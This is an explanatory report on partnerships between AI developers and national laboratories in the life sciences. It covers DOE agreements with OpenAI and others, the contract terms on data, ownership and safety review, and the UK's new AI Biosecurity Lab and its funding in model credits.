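# Partnerships between AI developers and national laboratories in the life sciences: structure, dual-use review and misuse risk

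## What are these partnerships, and why do they raise a dual-use question?

Since 2024, AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have worked with government research laboratories on biology. In the United States, their partners are mostly national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE), which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The UK government announced a new organisation for this work, the AI Biosecurity Lab, in October 2026. The joint work includes experiments on whether a chatbot can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, special access to AI models for government biologists, and attempts to build models that predict how living cells will respond to a treatment.

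AI developers and national laboratories hope these partnerships will speed up the development of drugs and vaccines and give earlier warning of outbreaks. But the knowledge an AI model supplies to help scientists defeat a pathogen can also help someone make or spread one.

### What a national laboratory is

A national laboratory is a large, government-funded research laboratory. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) has 17. According to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, they do research whose scale, equipment or mix of disciplines suits neither a university nor a company. Two of them, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design nuclear weapons and also appear repeatedly in AI work on biology.

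Most DOE laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a contractor (a university, nonprofit or company) supplies the managers and staff. Triad National Security, for example, runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE in charge of nuclear weapons. A biologist at Los Alamos therefore works for a private employer, but in a federal building and on a federal mission.

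The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, when the government asked the University of California to run Los Alamos. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets research objectives and the controls on security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles the day-to-day running. Recruitment was a large part of the reason for this arrangement, since many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff (Gallo 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). DOE can also change the contractor without breaking up the laboratory, but it does not always do so. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

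Nearly all the DOE laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, the legal category named in Gallo's title. Such a center can see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor cannot. In return, federal procurement rules require it to act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, to stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its activities fully to the agency that sponsors it. Those duties predate AI, but they are relevant when a laboratory tests a company's model while its scientists use that company's models in their own research, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI.

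### Why weapons laboratories do biology

The Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories took up biology because of radiation. DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to find out how radiation affected its workers, soldiers and anyone else exposed to it. McDonald (2026), in *The Blueprint of Living Things*, describes how Los Alamos scientists studied this in the 1940s and 1950s. One of them, the chemist Wright Langham, built "Plastic Man", a life-sized dummy containing real bone and tissue samples. Once biologists knew the structure of DNA, it made sense to look for radiation damage in cells and molecules, which drew the laboratory into genetics. In 1979, Los Alamos physicists set up a database of DNA sequences that became GenBank, a public database that now holds more than 4.7 billion sequences.

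Livermore's biomedical programme began later, in 1963, when the Commission set it up to study fallout. It had nine senior scientists, 30 support staff and a collection of animals, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The beginning of LLNL's biomedical program*. The team looked at how animals store radioactive substances and pass them along the food chain. In the 1970s Livermore biologists learned to sort cells and then chromosomes at high speed. The sorting technology of the two weapons laboratories became the basis for DOE's Human Genome Initiative of 1987, the forerunner of the Human Genome Project.

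In the 1990s the work expanded to defence against biological attack, and Livermore began to build detectors for biological agents. With Los Alamos, it deployed a system at the 2002 Winter Olympics that could detect a release in less than a day. That system became BioWatch, which now operates in cities across the United States. Los Alamos has also kept a database of HIV sequences since 1986. In 2020 its scientists adapted their HIV tools to show that the virus that causes COVID-19 was evolving to become more infectious, and they now use AI to look for new pathogens in wastewater.

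Biology is a small part of these laboratories' budgets. In fiscal year 2025, Los Alamos spent about $4.0 billion of federal research money and Livermore about $2.1 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. The federal health department supplied roughly $8 million of the Los Alamos total and $12 million of Livermore's. Its share understates spending on biology, because DOE and the defence and homeland security departments can fund it too. The laboratories offer AI developers a rare combination of pathogen expertise, very large computers and long experience handling secrets. In *Bioscience and Bioengineering*, Livermore lists among its specialities "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that US law regulates most tightly.

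### Dual use, biosafety, biosecurity and uplift

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but its results or methods could also cause harm. For example, a study might find the smallest amount of peanut that triggers an allergic reaction. A food company could use the result to label its products properly, and a malicious person could use it to harm someone with an allergy. Research on pathogens could cause far more harm, and its good and harmful uses overlap at least as closely. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told the Financial Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or vaccine (article republished by The Irish Times as *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*).

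Biosafety prevents accidental exposure or release, while biosecurity prevents theft, misuse and deliberate release. In a school laboratory that grows a harmless strain of bacteria, gloves and disinfectant are biosafety measures, while the lock on the fridge and the list of key holders are biosecurity measures. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* covers technology and information as well as biological material. This matters for AI because a model's contribution to a misuse attempt would be information.

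Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners succeed in making bacteria produce a coloured protein using only the internet, and 30 of another 100 succeed when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The choice between these figures matters when success is rare, because a rise from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 is only two percentage points but triples the number of people who succeed.

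Unlike an exam score, uplift is measured against a comparison group. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues wrote in a February 2026 paper, quoted by the Hindustan Times in *Silicon meets DNA*, that models score increasingly well on biology tests, but it was unclear whether they let novices outperform people with internet-only resources. A model can pass a test without helping a novice if the answer is easy to find online or if the novice's difficulty is poor pipetting technique. The same 10-point gain is a benefit if the novice is a student and a risk if the novice wants to hurt people, so an experiment that measures one also gives evidence about the other.

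### Measuring, access and building

The partnerships fall into three kinds, according to what the laboratory and the company do together.

Some partnerships measure what a model could help people do. In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it would study GPT-4o, a model that could take in speech and images as well as text, with Los Alamos. Participants would carry out ordinary laboratory tasks, such as putting foreign genetic material into a host organism, growing cells, or separating them in a centrifuge, and would show the model their equipment through a camera when something went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* gave the first example, which was helping someone with little skill in molecular biology get *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin. OpenAI had already found a "mild uplift" from its earlier model GPT-4 on biological threats, but only in written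 tasks, and describing a procedure is much easier than performing it on real samples.

The tasks were deliberately harmless substitutes for riskier ones that use similar skills, since researchers cannot ethically have volunteers build a weapon. As Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND told the Financial Times, "You can't test biology end to end". Researchers therefore have to infer from success at a harmless task whether someone would succeed at a dangerous one, and they could overestimate or underestimate the risk. The choice of participants also matters. OpenAI promised to test both experts and novices, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) described a test of experts only, even though its announcement gave the lower barrier for non-experts as the worry. Results from trained scientists would be better evidence of AI's usefulness as a research tool than of whether it could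 enable an amateur to cause harm.

In other partnerships the company gives laboratory scientists access to its models. At the largest single event, in February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories put more than 20,000 prompts to OpenAI's models in a day, by the company's own count in *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*. Most of this access has little to do with biology, but some is specifically for biological work. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, under what it calls trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Livermore among OpenAI's partners. Livermore scientists are examining whether AI can help them choose better candidates for medical countermeasures, the vaccines, drugs and diagnostics that protect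 against biological threats. OpenAI argues that those who defend against such threats need tools as powerful as the threats. Under trusted access, safety depends less on what the model refuses to do and more on who gets an account and how they use it.

The remaining partnerships build new biological models or the automated laboratories that supply them with data. OpenAI and Los Alamos work on protein and catalyst design, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In a much larger effort, DOE and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have partnered with Biohub, a philanthropic research organisation that develops AI for biology but is not an AI developer like OpenAI. ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* reports that DOE and Biohub will each invest at least $500 million over five years. The title uses "super intelligence"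 because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 has US agencies use that term for what federal law defines as artificial intelligence. The partners want models that predict how cells respond to interventions, and robotic laboratories would generate and check the data for them.

The Biohub partners intend their data to be open, and nobody can recall a public dataset the way a company can close a user's account. According to Axios, over a hundred scientists want stricter limits on who can obtain the sensitive biological data that AI models learn from. The Biohub data will describe how cells behave, and much of it may be very different from the data those scientists had in mind. Still, whoever decides which data are sensitive has to do so before publication.

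The kinds overlap, and Los Alamos and OpenAI have now done all three together. The main events so far run as follows.

- 10 July 2024: OpenAI and Los Alamos announce their laboratory study of GPT-4o.
- 30 January 2025: OpenAI agrees to put its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory.
- 28 February 2025: Scientists at nine national laboratories spend a day testing OpenAI's models on their own research questions.
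- July 2025: OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, the first model that it treats as highly capable in biology under its own safety rules.
- 18 December 2025: OpenAI and DOE sign a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that creates no project by itself, which OpenAI describes in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) as support for the Genesis Mission, the US programme for AI in science.
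- 16 April 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for selected customers.
- 22 July 2026: OpenAI promises GPT-Rosalind to selected national-laboratory biologists in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026).
- 28 July 2026: The White House releases the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July.
- Autumn 2026: DOE, NIH and Biohub sign their agreement on models of the cell.
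- 24 October 2026: The British government announces its laboratory in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Safeguards written for pathogens

AI developers bring some of the danger with them, as they acknowledge, whereas a company that sells a laboratory a microscope adds nothing to the danger of the samples already stored there. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the abilities that speed up science, such as reasoning over biological data and guiding experiments, could also help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats. It added that the need for laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times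 that scientists have reached no consensus on how large the danger is. The Cabinet Office nevertheless says that increasingly capable AI systems "create new biological risks". The same announcement welcomes up to £200 million in computing, credits, model access and technical help from two of the companies that make these systems.

Laboratory safeguards developed around physical materials, which staff can count, lock away and destroy, and which inspectors can check. These safeguards cannot control advice that a scientist has read on a screen and remembers. Until 2026, US oversight of risky biology relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, as Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The new policy instead considers the likely consequences of the research, but its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the most worrying kind of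 experiment, still begins with a scientist enhancing a biological agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and in biology done entirely by computer, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance includes measures against risks from AI, as Medical Laboratory Observer reported in *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), but these are not binding unless a government or laboratory adopts them.

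A national laboratory that adopts an AI model has rules for the organisms it keeps but, so far, few for what the model adds to its scientists' abilities. The company that knows the model best also has a reason to want it used. This leaves open who should decide whether a given use of the model is safe enough, and on what evidence.

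## How are the American partnerships set up, and who answers for what?

Who decides whether a use of an AI model is safe enough depends partly on which documents the laboratory and the company have signed. American partnerships use several kinds, and one company might have a statement of intent and a funding agreement with DOE, plus a research agreement with the contractor that runs Los Alamos. The statement of intent creates almost no duties, but the funding and research agreements create many, including some that concern dangerous biology.

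### What the executive order requires

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The mission aims to bring federal scientific data, government supercomputers and private AI together on one platform, where researchers will train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The energy secretary runs the programme inside DOE, and the president's science adviser gives it general direction. The order required the secretary to list national challenges in six fields, including biotechnology.

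For partnerships with outsiders, the energy secretary must produce:

- standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing;
- policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those that come from experiments directed by an AI;
- strict, uniform rules for outsiders who use federal data, models and computers, covering classified information, privacy and export controls;
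- procedures for vetting the people and organisations that seek access.

The secretary must also keep federal research assets secure and get the most public benefit from the partnerships. The order does not mention biosafety, pathogens or misuse of results. Its security provisions are meant to keep unauthorized people away from federal data and computers. They would not stop a fully vetted biologist from using the platform to produce a dangerous design, so other rules would have to do that.

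The secretary must report to the president each year on the platform, its users, its scientific results and the partnerships, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. The required topics do not include accidents, security breaches or projects that DOE turned down.

### From a memorandum to a model on a laboratory's computer

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced 24 memorandums of understanding on 18 December 2025. The signatories had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the department, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as chip makers, cloud companies, the consultancy Accenture and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions. Being on the list therefore does not show that a company works on biology or that anyone has checked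 its safeguards.

The documents that the press release calls "agreements" commit the parties to little. OpenAI describes its own as a framework for sharing information and coordinating, and says a later agreement would define the work and rules for any project. On that description, a company that has signed only a memorandum has agreed to talk but has no task or budget, and no laboratory could use the memorandum to demand access to the company's models.

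The Department of Energy (DOE) created the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 as a single point of access for information, working groups and possible partnerships (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). By July it had 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic members alongside all 17 national laboratories. DOE (2026) put the support members had promised at more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. That total mixes cash with services, so it is hard to compare with a research budget.

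The laboratories have a practical reason to want this help. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that the gap between the computing they had and what they could use was "massive", according to Zhang. A laboratory that relies on a partner for computers or models may find it harder to refuse that partner's other requests.

A cooperative research and development agreement is a contract in which a laboratory and an outside partner agree to do a named piece of research together and settle in advance who will own the results. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. The executive order names these agreements as one form the secretary may use. The "AI Bridge Agreement" in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) is based on the same statute as these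 agreements. The AI Bridge Agreement is a short standard contract between a laboratory and a company or university that has won Genesis money.

That money comes through an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible federal research agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or loan. Many of the rules that apply automatically to grants do not apply to Other Transactions, so this type of agreement imposes a duty only if the duty is written into its text or into the law on such transactions.

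DOE pays the company through the Other Transaction agreement and the laboratory through its operating contract. The Bridge Agreement connects the company and the laboratory, and no money passes between them. The contractor that operates the laboratory, rather than DOE, signs the Bridge Agreement on the laboratory's behalf. At Los Alamos, the company's counterpart would therefore be Triad National Security, and any contractor that replaced Triad would take on its obligations.

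A company can also install its model on a laboratory's own machine. By December 2025 OpenAI had installed its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, on Venado. The three weapons laboratories share them. This is a practical arrangement more than a legal form, and OpenAI's account doesn't give its terms, but it probably shifts control from the company to the laboratory. When scientists reach a model over the internet, the company runs the computer and can watch for suspicious requests or close an account. On a government machine, the laboratory decides who logs in and which data go in, and the company may need the laboratory's help to notice misuse. The arrangement is also hard to undo once scientists at three laboratories have built their work around the model.

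### The expansion of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 the Genesis Mission became a government-wide programme. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments of money, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies. The number of national challenges rose from 26 to 33, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), and several are biological. In one, five agencies will combine their biological data with AI models and automated laboratories to predict how whole living systems behave from their genes and proteins. In another, six agencies will use AI to spot unusual biological signals, trace where a threat came from and speed up the design of countermeasures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) calls its part the *Bio Genesis Mission*.

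DOE's share was 278 research projects, of which, by the department's count, national laboratories lead 87, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The project teams come from 342 institutions, which Skinner (2026) breaks down into 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories and 27 others. Companies lead only 7 per cent of the projects but are the largest group of participants, so most of them will come under the programme's rules as members of a team led by another institution.

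The Department of Energy's call for proposals offered $293 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* gives the same figure and adds that the call drew about 5,000 submissions. Skinner also reports that the 278 awards share up to $5 billion, but this appears to confuse the whole government's commitments with DOE's. DOE gave no total for the awards, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. If the whole $293 million went to the 278 projects, they would average about $1 million each, but the sizes vary widely, and the largest, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years.

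Most of the projects MeriTalk names concern energy, minerals and physics, and biology gets more attention elsewhere in the programme. MIT describes the projects as selected for award negotiations, so in July the teams still had to agree their terms with DOE.

The largest biological item with a published budget is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a high-performance computing project that the defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War) is developing with Lawrence Livermore. It gets $30 million in fiscal year 2026, and the department projects $150 million for 2027. The 2027 figure is about half the total DOE offered in its March call and more than ten times what the federal health department spent at Livermore in 2025, though some of it may go elsewhere. According to Military Aerospace's *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative*,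 the Forge will support research in biotechnology, human health and biosecurity. It is the centrepiece of a larger commitment, which GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* puts at more than $200 million in 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027.

The defence department and the National Nuclear Security Administration had earlier planned a biodefence supercomputer at Livermore. MeriTalk reported that they meant to open it to allied governments, universities and industry for tracking outbreaks, describing threats and developing countermeasures. The Forge may build on that machine. If the Forge has equally varied users, who may run what on it will matter as much as its budget.

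### Who owns the results and the data

DOE posted its sample agreements on 31 March 2026, two weeks after announcing its call, while teams were still preparing applications. The samples are the fullest public account of what DOE expects from a company that works with one of its laboratories. Signed agreements may differ because negotiators can edit the terms, and the samples do not cover the defence department's Forge or NIH funding.

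An award contains a funding agreement and appendices on tasks, patents and data. The team members then sign a project agreement among themselves. If the team includes a national laboratory, they normally use the Bridge Agreement and an accompanying Data Use Agreement, which contains most of the terms specific to AI.

Suppose a company brings a general AI model, Livermore brings measurements of how antibodies bind to viruses, and the two train the model further on those measurements. Under the Department of Energy's sample terms, the company still owns the original model. Livermore gets a free licence to use it, but only for the project, and the company can revoke it. When the project ends, Livermore needs a separate licence to keep using the original model.

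The sample leaves the ownership of the further-trained model to negotiation and offers three options:

- The party that did the training owns the new weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its answers), subject to the licence on the original model.
- The laboratory and the company own the new weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the model's design and training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task.

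Under the third option, the company would own the weights that contain what the model learned from Livermore's measurements. The laboratory would get a licence to use them for government purposes and for the project.

For everything else, each party owns what it develops alone and shares what the two develop together. This covers datasets, code, prompts, outputs and test suites, including the questions that a Livermore scientist types into the model. Each party may use all of this material for its own internal, non-commercial research, but must coordinate with the other before selling it or passing it to outsiders.

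The word "non-commercial" would seem to bar an AI company from training its next commercial model on a laboratory's data. The sample also forbids anyone to put protected or sensitive data into a generative AI service unless the data's owner approves and the service is set not to train on the data.

The company keeps the patent rights to its inventions, and the government gets a permanent free licence to use them. DOE can require the company to license an invention to others in some circumstances, including when there is an unmet health or safety need. The laboratory's operating contract determines the rights to the laboratory's own inventions, and the company gets an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to them in an agreed field.

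DOE offers open and proprietary versions of its data terms. Under the open version, the government may publish anything the team delivers. Under the proprietary version, the team can mark the data it prepares and the data its models generate as protected. The Data Use Agreement sets the protection period at five years, during which the government and its laboratories can use the data but may not publish them. This period is meant to protect commercial value, and its length does not depend on how dangerous the data might be. A separate term allows safety restrictions to continue after the five years.

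### Foreign ownership and conflicts of interest

The Department of Energy's sample funding agreement goes into great detail about foreign influence. Articles 5.1 to 5.6 impose the following rules:

- A foreign organisation cannot receive an award unless DOE grants a waiver.
- No company on the team, and no parent of the company that holds the award, may be under the ownership, control or direction of a "country of concern". The list begins with China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus, and DOE can add to it on its own authority.
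- Nobody who takes part in certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes may work on the project.
- Senior researchers must disclose their other funding and their foreign connections, and update most changes within 15 business days.
- All the work must take place in the United States unless DOE agrees otherwise in writing.

DOE reviews these risks after it selects a project and throughout the work. It can exclude a person or a company, restrict access to data, narrow the project, take back money or end the agreement. Nobody can appeal its review decisions.

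The prohibition concerns ownership and control, so it would not by itself exclude a company with a small foreign shareholder, though the review can still consider other kinds of undue influence. The general rule against foreign organisations does not bar foreign governments from the programme. GovCon Wire reported that Japan became the first international participant in June 2026, through a $1 billion partnership with DOE.

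The company also may not give non-public data, or rights in the project's inventions, to an organisation owned or controlled by a country of concern without DOE's written approval. For two years after the project, the same restriction covers organisations outside US jurisdiction. Neither restriction applies to free release to the general public. A company could therefore breach its agreement by sending a biological model to a Chinese laboratory, but these two clauses would not stop it from publishing the model worldwide. Separate safety terms restrict publication.

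Article 5.7 deals with conflicts of interest in much less detail. The company must have a policy that covers its board members, senior executives and the organisation as a whole, and must show it to DOE on request. If the company finds a possible conflict, it must tell DOE in writing, and the two then work out a plan to manage it.

The funding agreement defines an organisational conflict as one in which the company is unable, or appears unable, to be impartial. That definition does not cover the concern at Los Alamos, which is whether the laboratory can be impartial towards OpenAI. Neither the Bridge Agreement nor the Data Use Agreement has a conflict clause, so the laboratory's duty to stay objective comes from its status as a federally funded research centre. The company writes its own conflict policy and reports its own conflicts, but DOE investigates foreign influence.

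### When a laboratory can stop the work

Article 5.1 of the funding agreement and clause 10 of the Bridge Agreement both let a laboratory order a company to stop all or part of its activities. It can do so if the company has failed to comply with rules on safety, health, access to information, security or the environment, or with the requirements of DOE or the laboratory. The Bridge Agreement covers activities "at the Laboratory", while the funding agreement more broadly covers activities "with" the laboratory.

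The laboratory can use this power quickly and without Washington's permission, but only when a rule has been broken. For example, it can stop an experiment if the company goes ahead without the biosafety approval the laboratory requires. If the team has followed every rule but the model starts to produce designs that alarm the scientists, the laboratory has no written stop-work power for that case. It would have to find a requirement that the company had breached, persuade the company to pause, or give 30 days' notice to end the Bridge Agreement.

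The stop order may also have little effect on an AI company in particular. The laboratory can end a visiting engineer's bench work by denying access to the site, but the company does not need that access to keep running a model on its own servers, and it may already have improved the model with the project's data. Article 5.1 might cover that work if it counts as an activity "with" the laboratory, but this would be unclear until a dispute arose.

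DOE has its own powers as the funder. Under the milestone version of the funding agreement, it pays for each piece of work only after accepting it, and it can end the agreement if the company misses a deadline. It can also end the agreement for a serious breach, or without a reason on 30 days' notice. Under the version that reimburses costs, the company can draw money in advance, so DOE has less to withhold. Under both versions, DOE officials may visit the company and federal auditors may ask for its documents. A company that disputes a breach can appeal to a senior official, who also works at DOE.

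### Whether the terms cover biological misuse

The sample terms cover biological misuse in the Data Use Agreement, near the end of the Department of Energy's file. The funding agreement has no clause about pathogens, and the list of contents doesn't show that another document covers them. The Data Use Agreement classes as "high-risk" any AI system whose misuse or failure could seriously affect biosafety, national security or several other areas. Under the heading "Safety Review", it gives pathogen design as an example of a harmful capability, along with chemical weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

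Before the parties release a model or dataset that could enable such harm, or let outsiders use it, they must carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing, in which testers try to get harmful results from a system. They must follow whichever National Institute of Standards and Technology standard applies to the project when doing both. The parties may also keep a high-risk model private or restrict access to it. If they release it, they must attach usage limits and technical safeguards that match the risk. They must keep training records that would support a later safety audit and write a summary of known risks for each model they release.

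In the antibody example, before publishing their model, Livermore and the company would have to test whether it could also help someone design a virus that escapes antibodies. They would not have to run that test before their own scientists began using the model, because the safety review applies only to release and external use. The project might therefore explore dangerous designs for months before any review.

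In this review, the laboratory and the company that want to release the model also choose the testers and decide whether the result is good enough. The sample sets no pass mark and does not require anyone outside the project to look at the results.

This arrangement can be defended. Few people outside Livermore know more about dangerous pathogens than its staff, and the company knows best how its model fails. The laboratory also has a reputation to protect, and external distribution requires the two parties to coordinate, so a company could not properly publish a shared model without the laboratory's knowledge. But both parties gain from a release, through publications or sales. DOE did not accept self-assessment on foreign influence, which it investigates and decides on itself.

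DOE could guard against misuse more strongly through the tasks it pays for. The sample text for a model-building task requires the design to reduce the risk of misuse or unauthorised access. If a signed agreement included this requirement, DOE could refuse to accept a model that lacked such safeguards. But the requirement is in square brackets, like other passages that negotiators are to fill in or adapt, so it may not appear in every agreement. The samples also predate the 2026 high-risk research policy, which has its own compliance terms.

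### Who pays for harm, and who can report a danger

The company bears most of the financial liability for harm. In the Department of Energy's sample funding agreement, the company must cover the government's liability and legal costs for death, injury or damage to property or the environment that results from the project, unless government employees were directly at fault. Under the Bridge Agreement, the company must also cover the laboratory contractor for injury or damage caused by products or services that the company, or anyone it licenses, derives from the joint work, unless the harm results from the contractor's own negligence.

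These clauses are better suited to harm from a faulty medical device than from a biological weapon. If a stranger used a published model to make a pathogen, the company might owe the government its costs because the harm resulted from the project, or it might argue that the stranger's crime was the cause. An epidemic could also cost far more than any company could pay. The duty to pay may make companies more careful, but it cannot replace a review before release.

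The company's employees have some protection if they report a danger. The sample forbids the company to use confidentiality agreements that stop staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. Any confidentiality policy the company applies to the project must also preserve existing legal rights to report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A researcher who thought a safety assessment had missed something could therefore report it to the department's inspector general if the law already protected that kind of report.

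## How has the United Kingdom set up its AI Biosecurity Lab?

The British government is creating a new organisation for AI companies to work with, the AI Biosecurity Lab, whereas the US Department of Energy brought them into its existing laboratories. The lab, announced on 24 October 2026, will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. It is part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative worth £165 million. The other £65 million will pay for better disease surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

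Three public bodies also belong to the initiative. The UK Health Security Agency handles outbreaks in people, the Animal and Plant Health Agency deals with animal and plant diseases, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research for the armed forces. They already collaborate, and the government is formalising that work through a network of national biosecurity centres, which it owns and operates, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. The new lab's staff will work for neither the state, as scientists at these centres do, nor a contractor, as those at Los Alamos do.

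### The first tasks

The lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. To detect threats, a model could, for example, read the genetic sequences in a wastewater sample and flag any that match no known virus. The startup Radical Numerics already has a model that it says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Both kinds of work are defensive but also dual-use. A model that can recognise an engineered virus, for instance, could help an attacker check whether a virus would escape detection.

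The lab will also work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which approves medicines in Britain, on preparing for health emergencies and on how to regulate AI-designed medicines. The regulator will need to know what evidence to ask for when nobody can fully explain why a model chose a particular molecule.

The lab's first tasks do not include measuring whether chatbots help people misuse biology. The AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests new AI models, and the Treasury gave it another £120 million in the same package. By contrast, Los Alamos both tests and uses OpenAI's models. The British separation should make it easier for testers to stay impartial, because the lab that depends on a company's credits will not be the main tester of that company's models. The two roles could still overlap, since the lab's mission includes threats that advances in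 AI make possible.

### What each company promised

The Cabinet Office lists four company partners:

- OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits. It will also give the lab trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for work on biological defence.
- Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access to its models and dedicated technical support.
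- Google DeepMind's scientists and biosecurity experts will join research projects. The company "will look to provide" trusted access to its general model, Gemini, and to its specialised science models.
- Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models of biology, will provide its models and technical expertise.

OpenAI has promised a specific sum, Anthropic has promised up to a set maximum, and the other two have named no amount. Google DeepMind has said only that it hopes to give access. It already runs a "bioresilience" programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports more than 15 partnerships, so the British lab would be one partner among many.

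The Treasury describes the whole £200 million as model credits, while the Cabinet Office's list includes computing, access and technical support. If Anthropic's staff time counts towards its £100 million, the lab will get fewer credits than the Treasury's wording suggests.

### What a model credit can buy

Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is model credits rather than cash. A model credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's AI model. AI companies usually charge business customers by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and each request reduces the balance. Customers can normally spend credits only with the company that issued them, at the prices that company sets.

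Up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million headline figure is in credits, which cannot pay for physical experiments. If the lab wanted to find a treatment for a new virus, credits could pay for a model to read the scientific literature, suggest a thousand molecules and write the software that ranks them. They could not pay for a chemist to make the best ten, or for a high-containment room to test them on the virus. The lab would have to fund that work from its £100 million of government money, unless philanthropic donors, whom the government also hopes to attract, covered some of it.

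A credit also usually costs the company less than its face value. If the lab would never have bought the service, the company loses no sale and pays only to run the model. The lab gains the full face value only if it would otherwise have spent that much on those models.

Credits can also influence research. A scientist with a large free balance at OpenAI will tend to use OpenAI's models, even if a rival's model, or an open one the lab could run on its own machines, suits the problem better. By the time the credits run out, the lab may have written much of its software for those models and would then have to pay the normal price or rewrite that software. The government has not said how long the credits last.

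The computing power is still worth having, because a new lab would struggle to buy this much with public money and also hire scientists. American laboratories with far larger budgets have complained of a computing shortage. Payment in computing power is also becoming common in Britain. Stan reports that earlier in October the chip maker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to UK research on AI safety.

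The lab's two largest company contributions both come from American firms, which sits awkwardly with one of the government's stated aims. In the Treasury's release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Basecamp's models, and any that the lab builds itself, could reduce that dependence.

### What the government has not settled

When the government announced the lab, it did not name a director, site or start date, or say how long the £100 million would last. The lab would have £50 million a year if the money covered two years, but £20 million a year if it covered five. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) converts the sum to $134 million, though its headline mistakenly gives euros instead of pounds. That is slightly less than the US defence department projects for its Digital Biosecurity Forge in 2027 alone.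 *Budget Bytes*, a summary published by the technology trade body techUK after the 28 October Budget, lists the same sums for the initiative and the lab.

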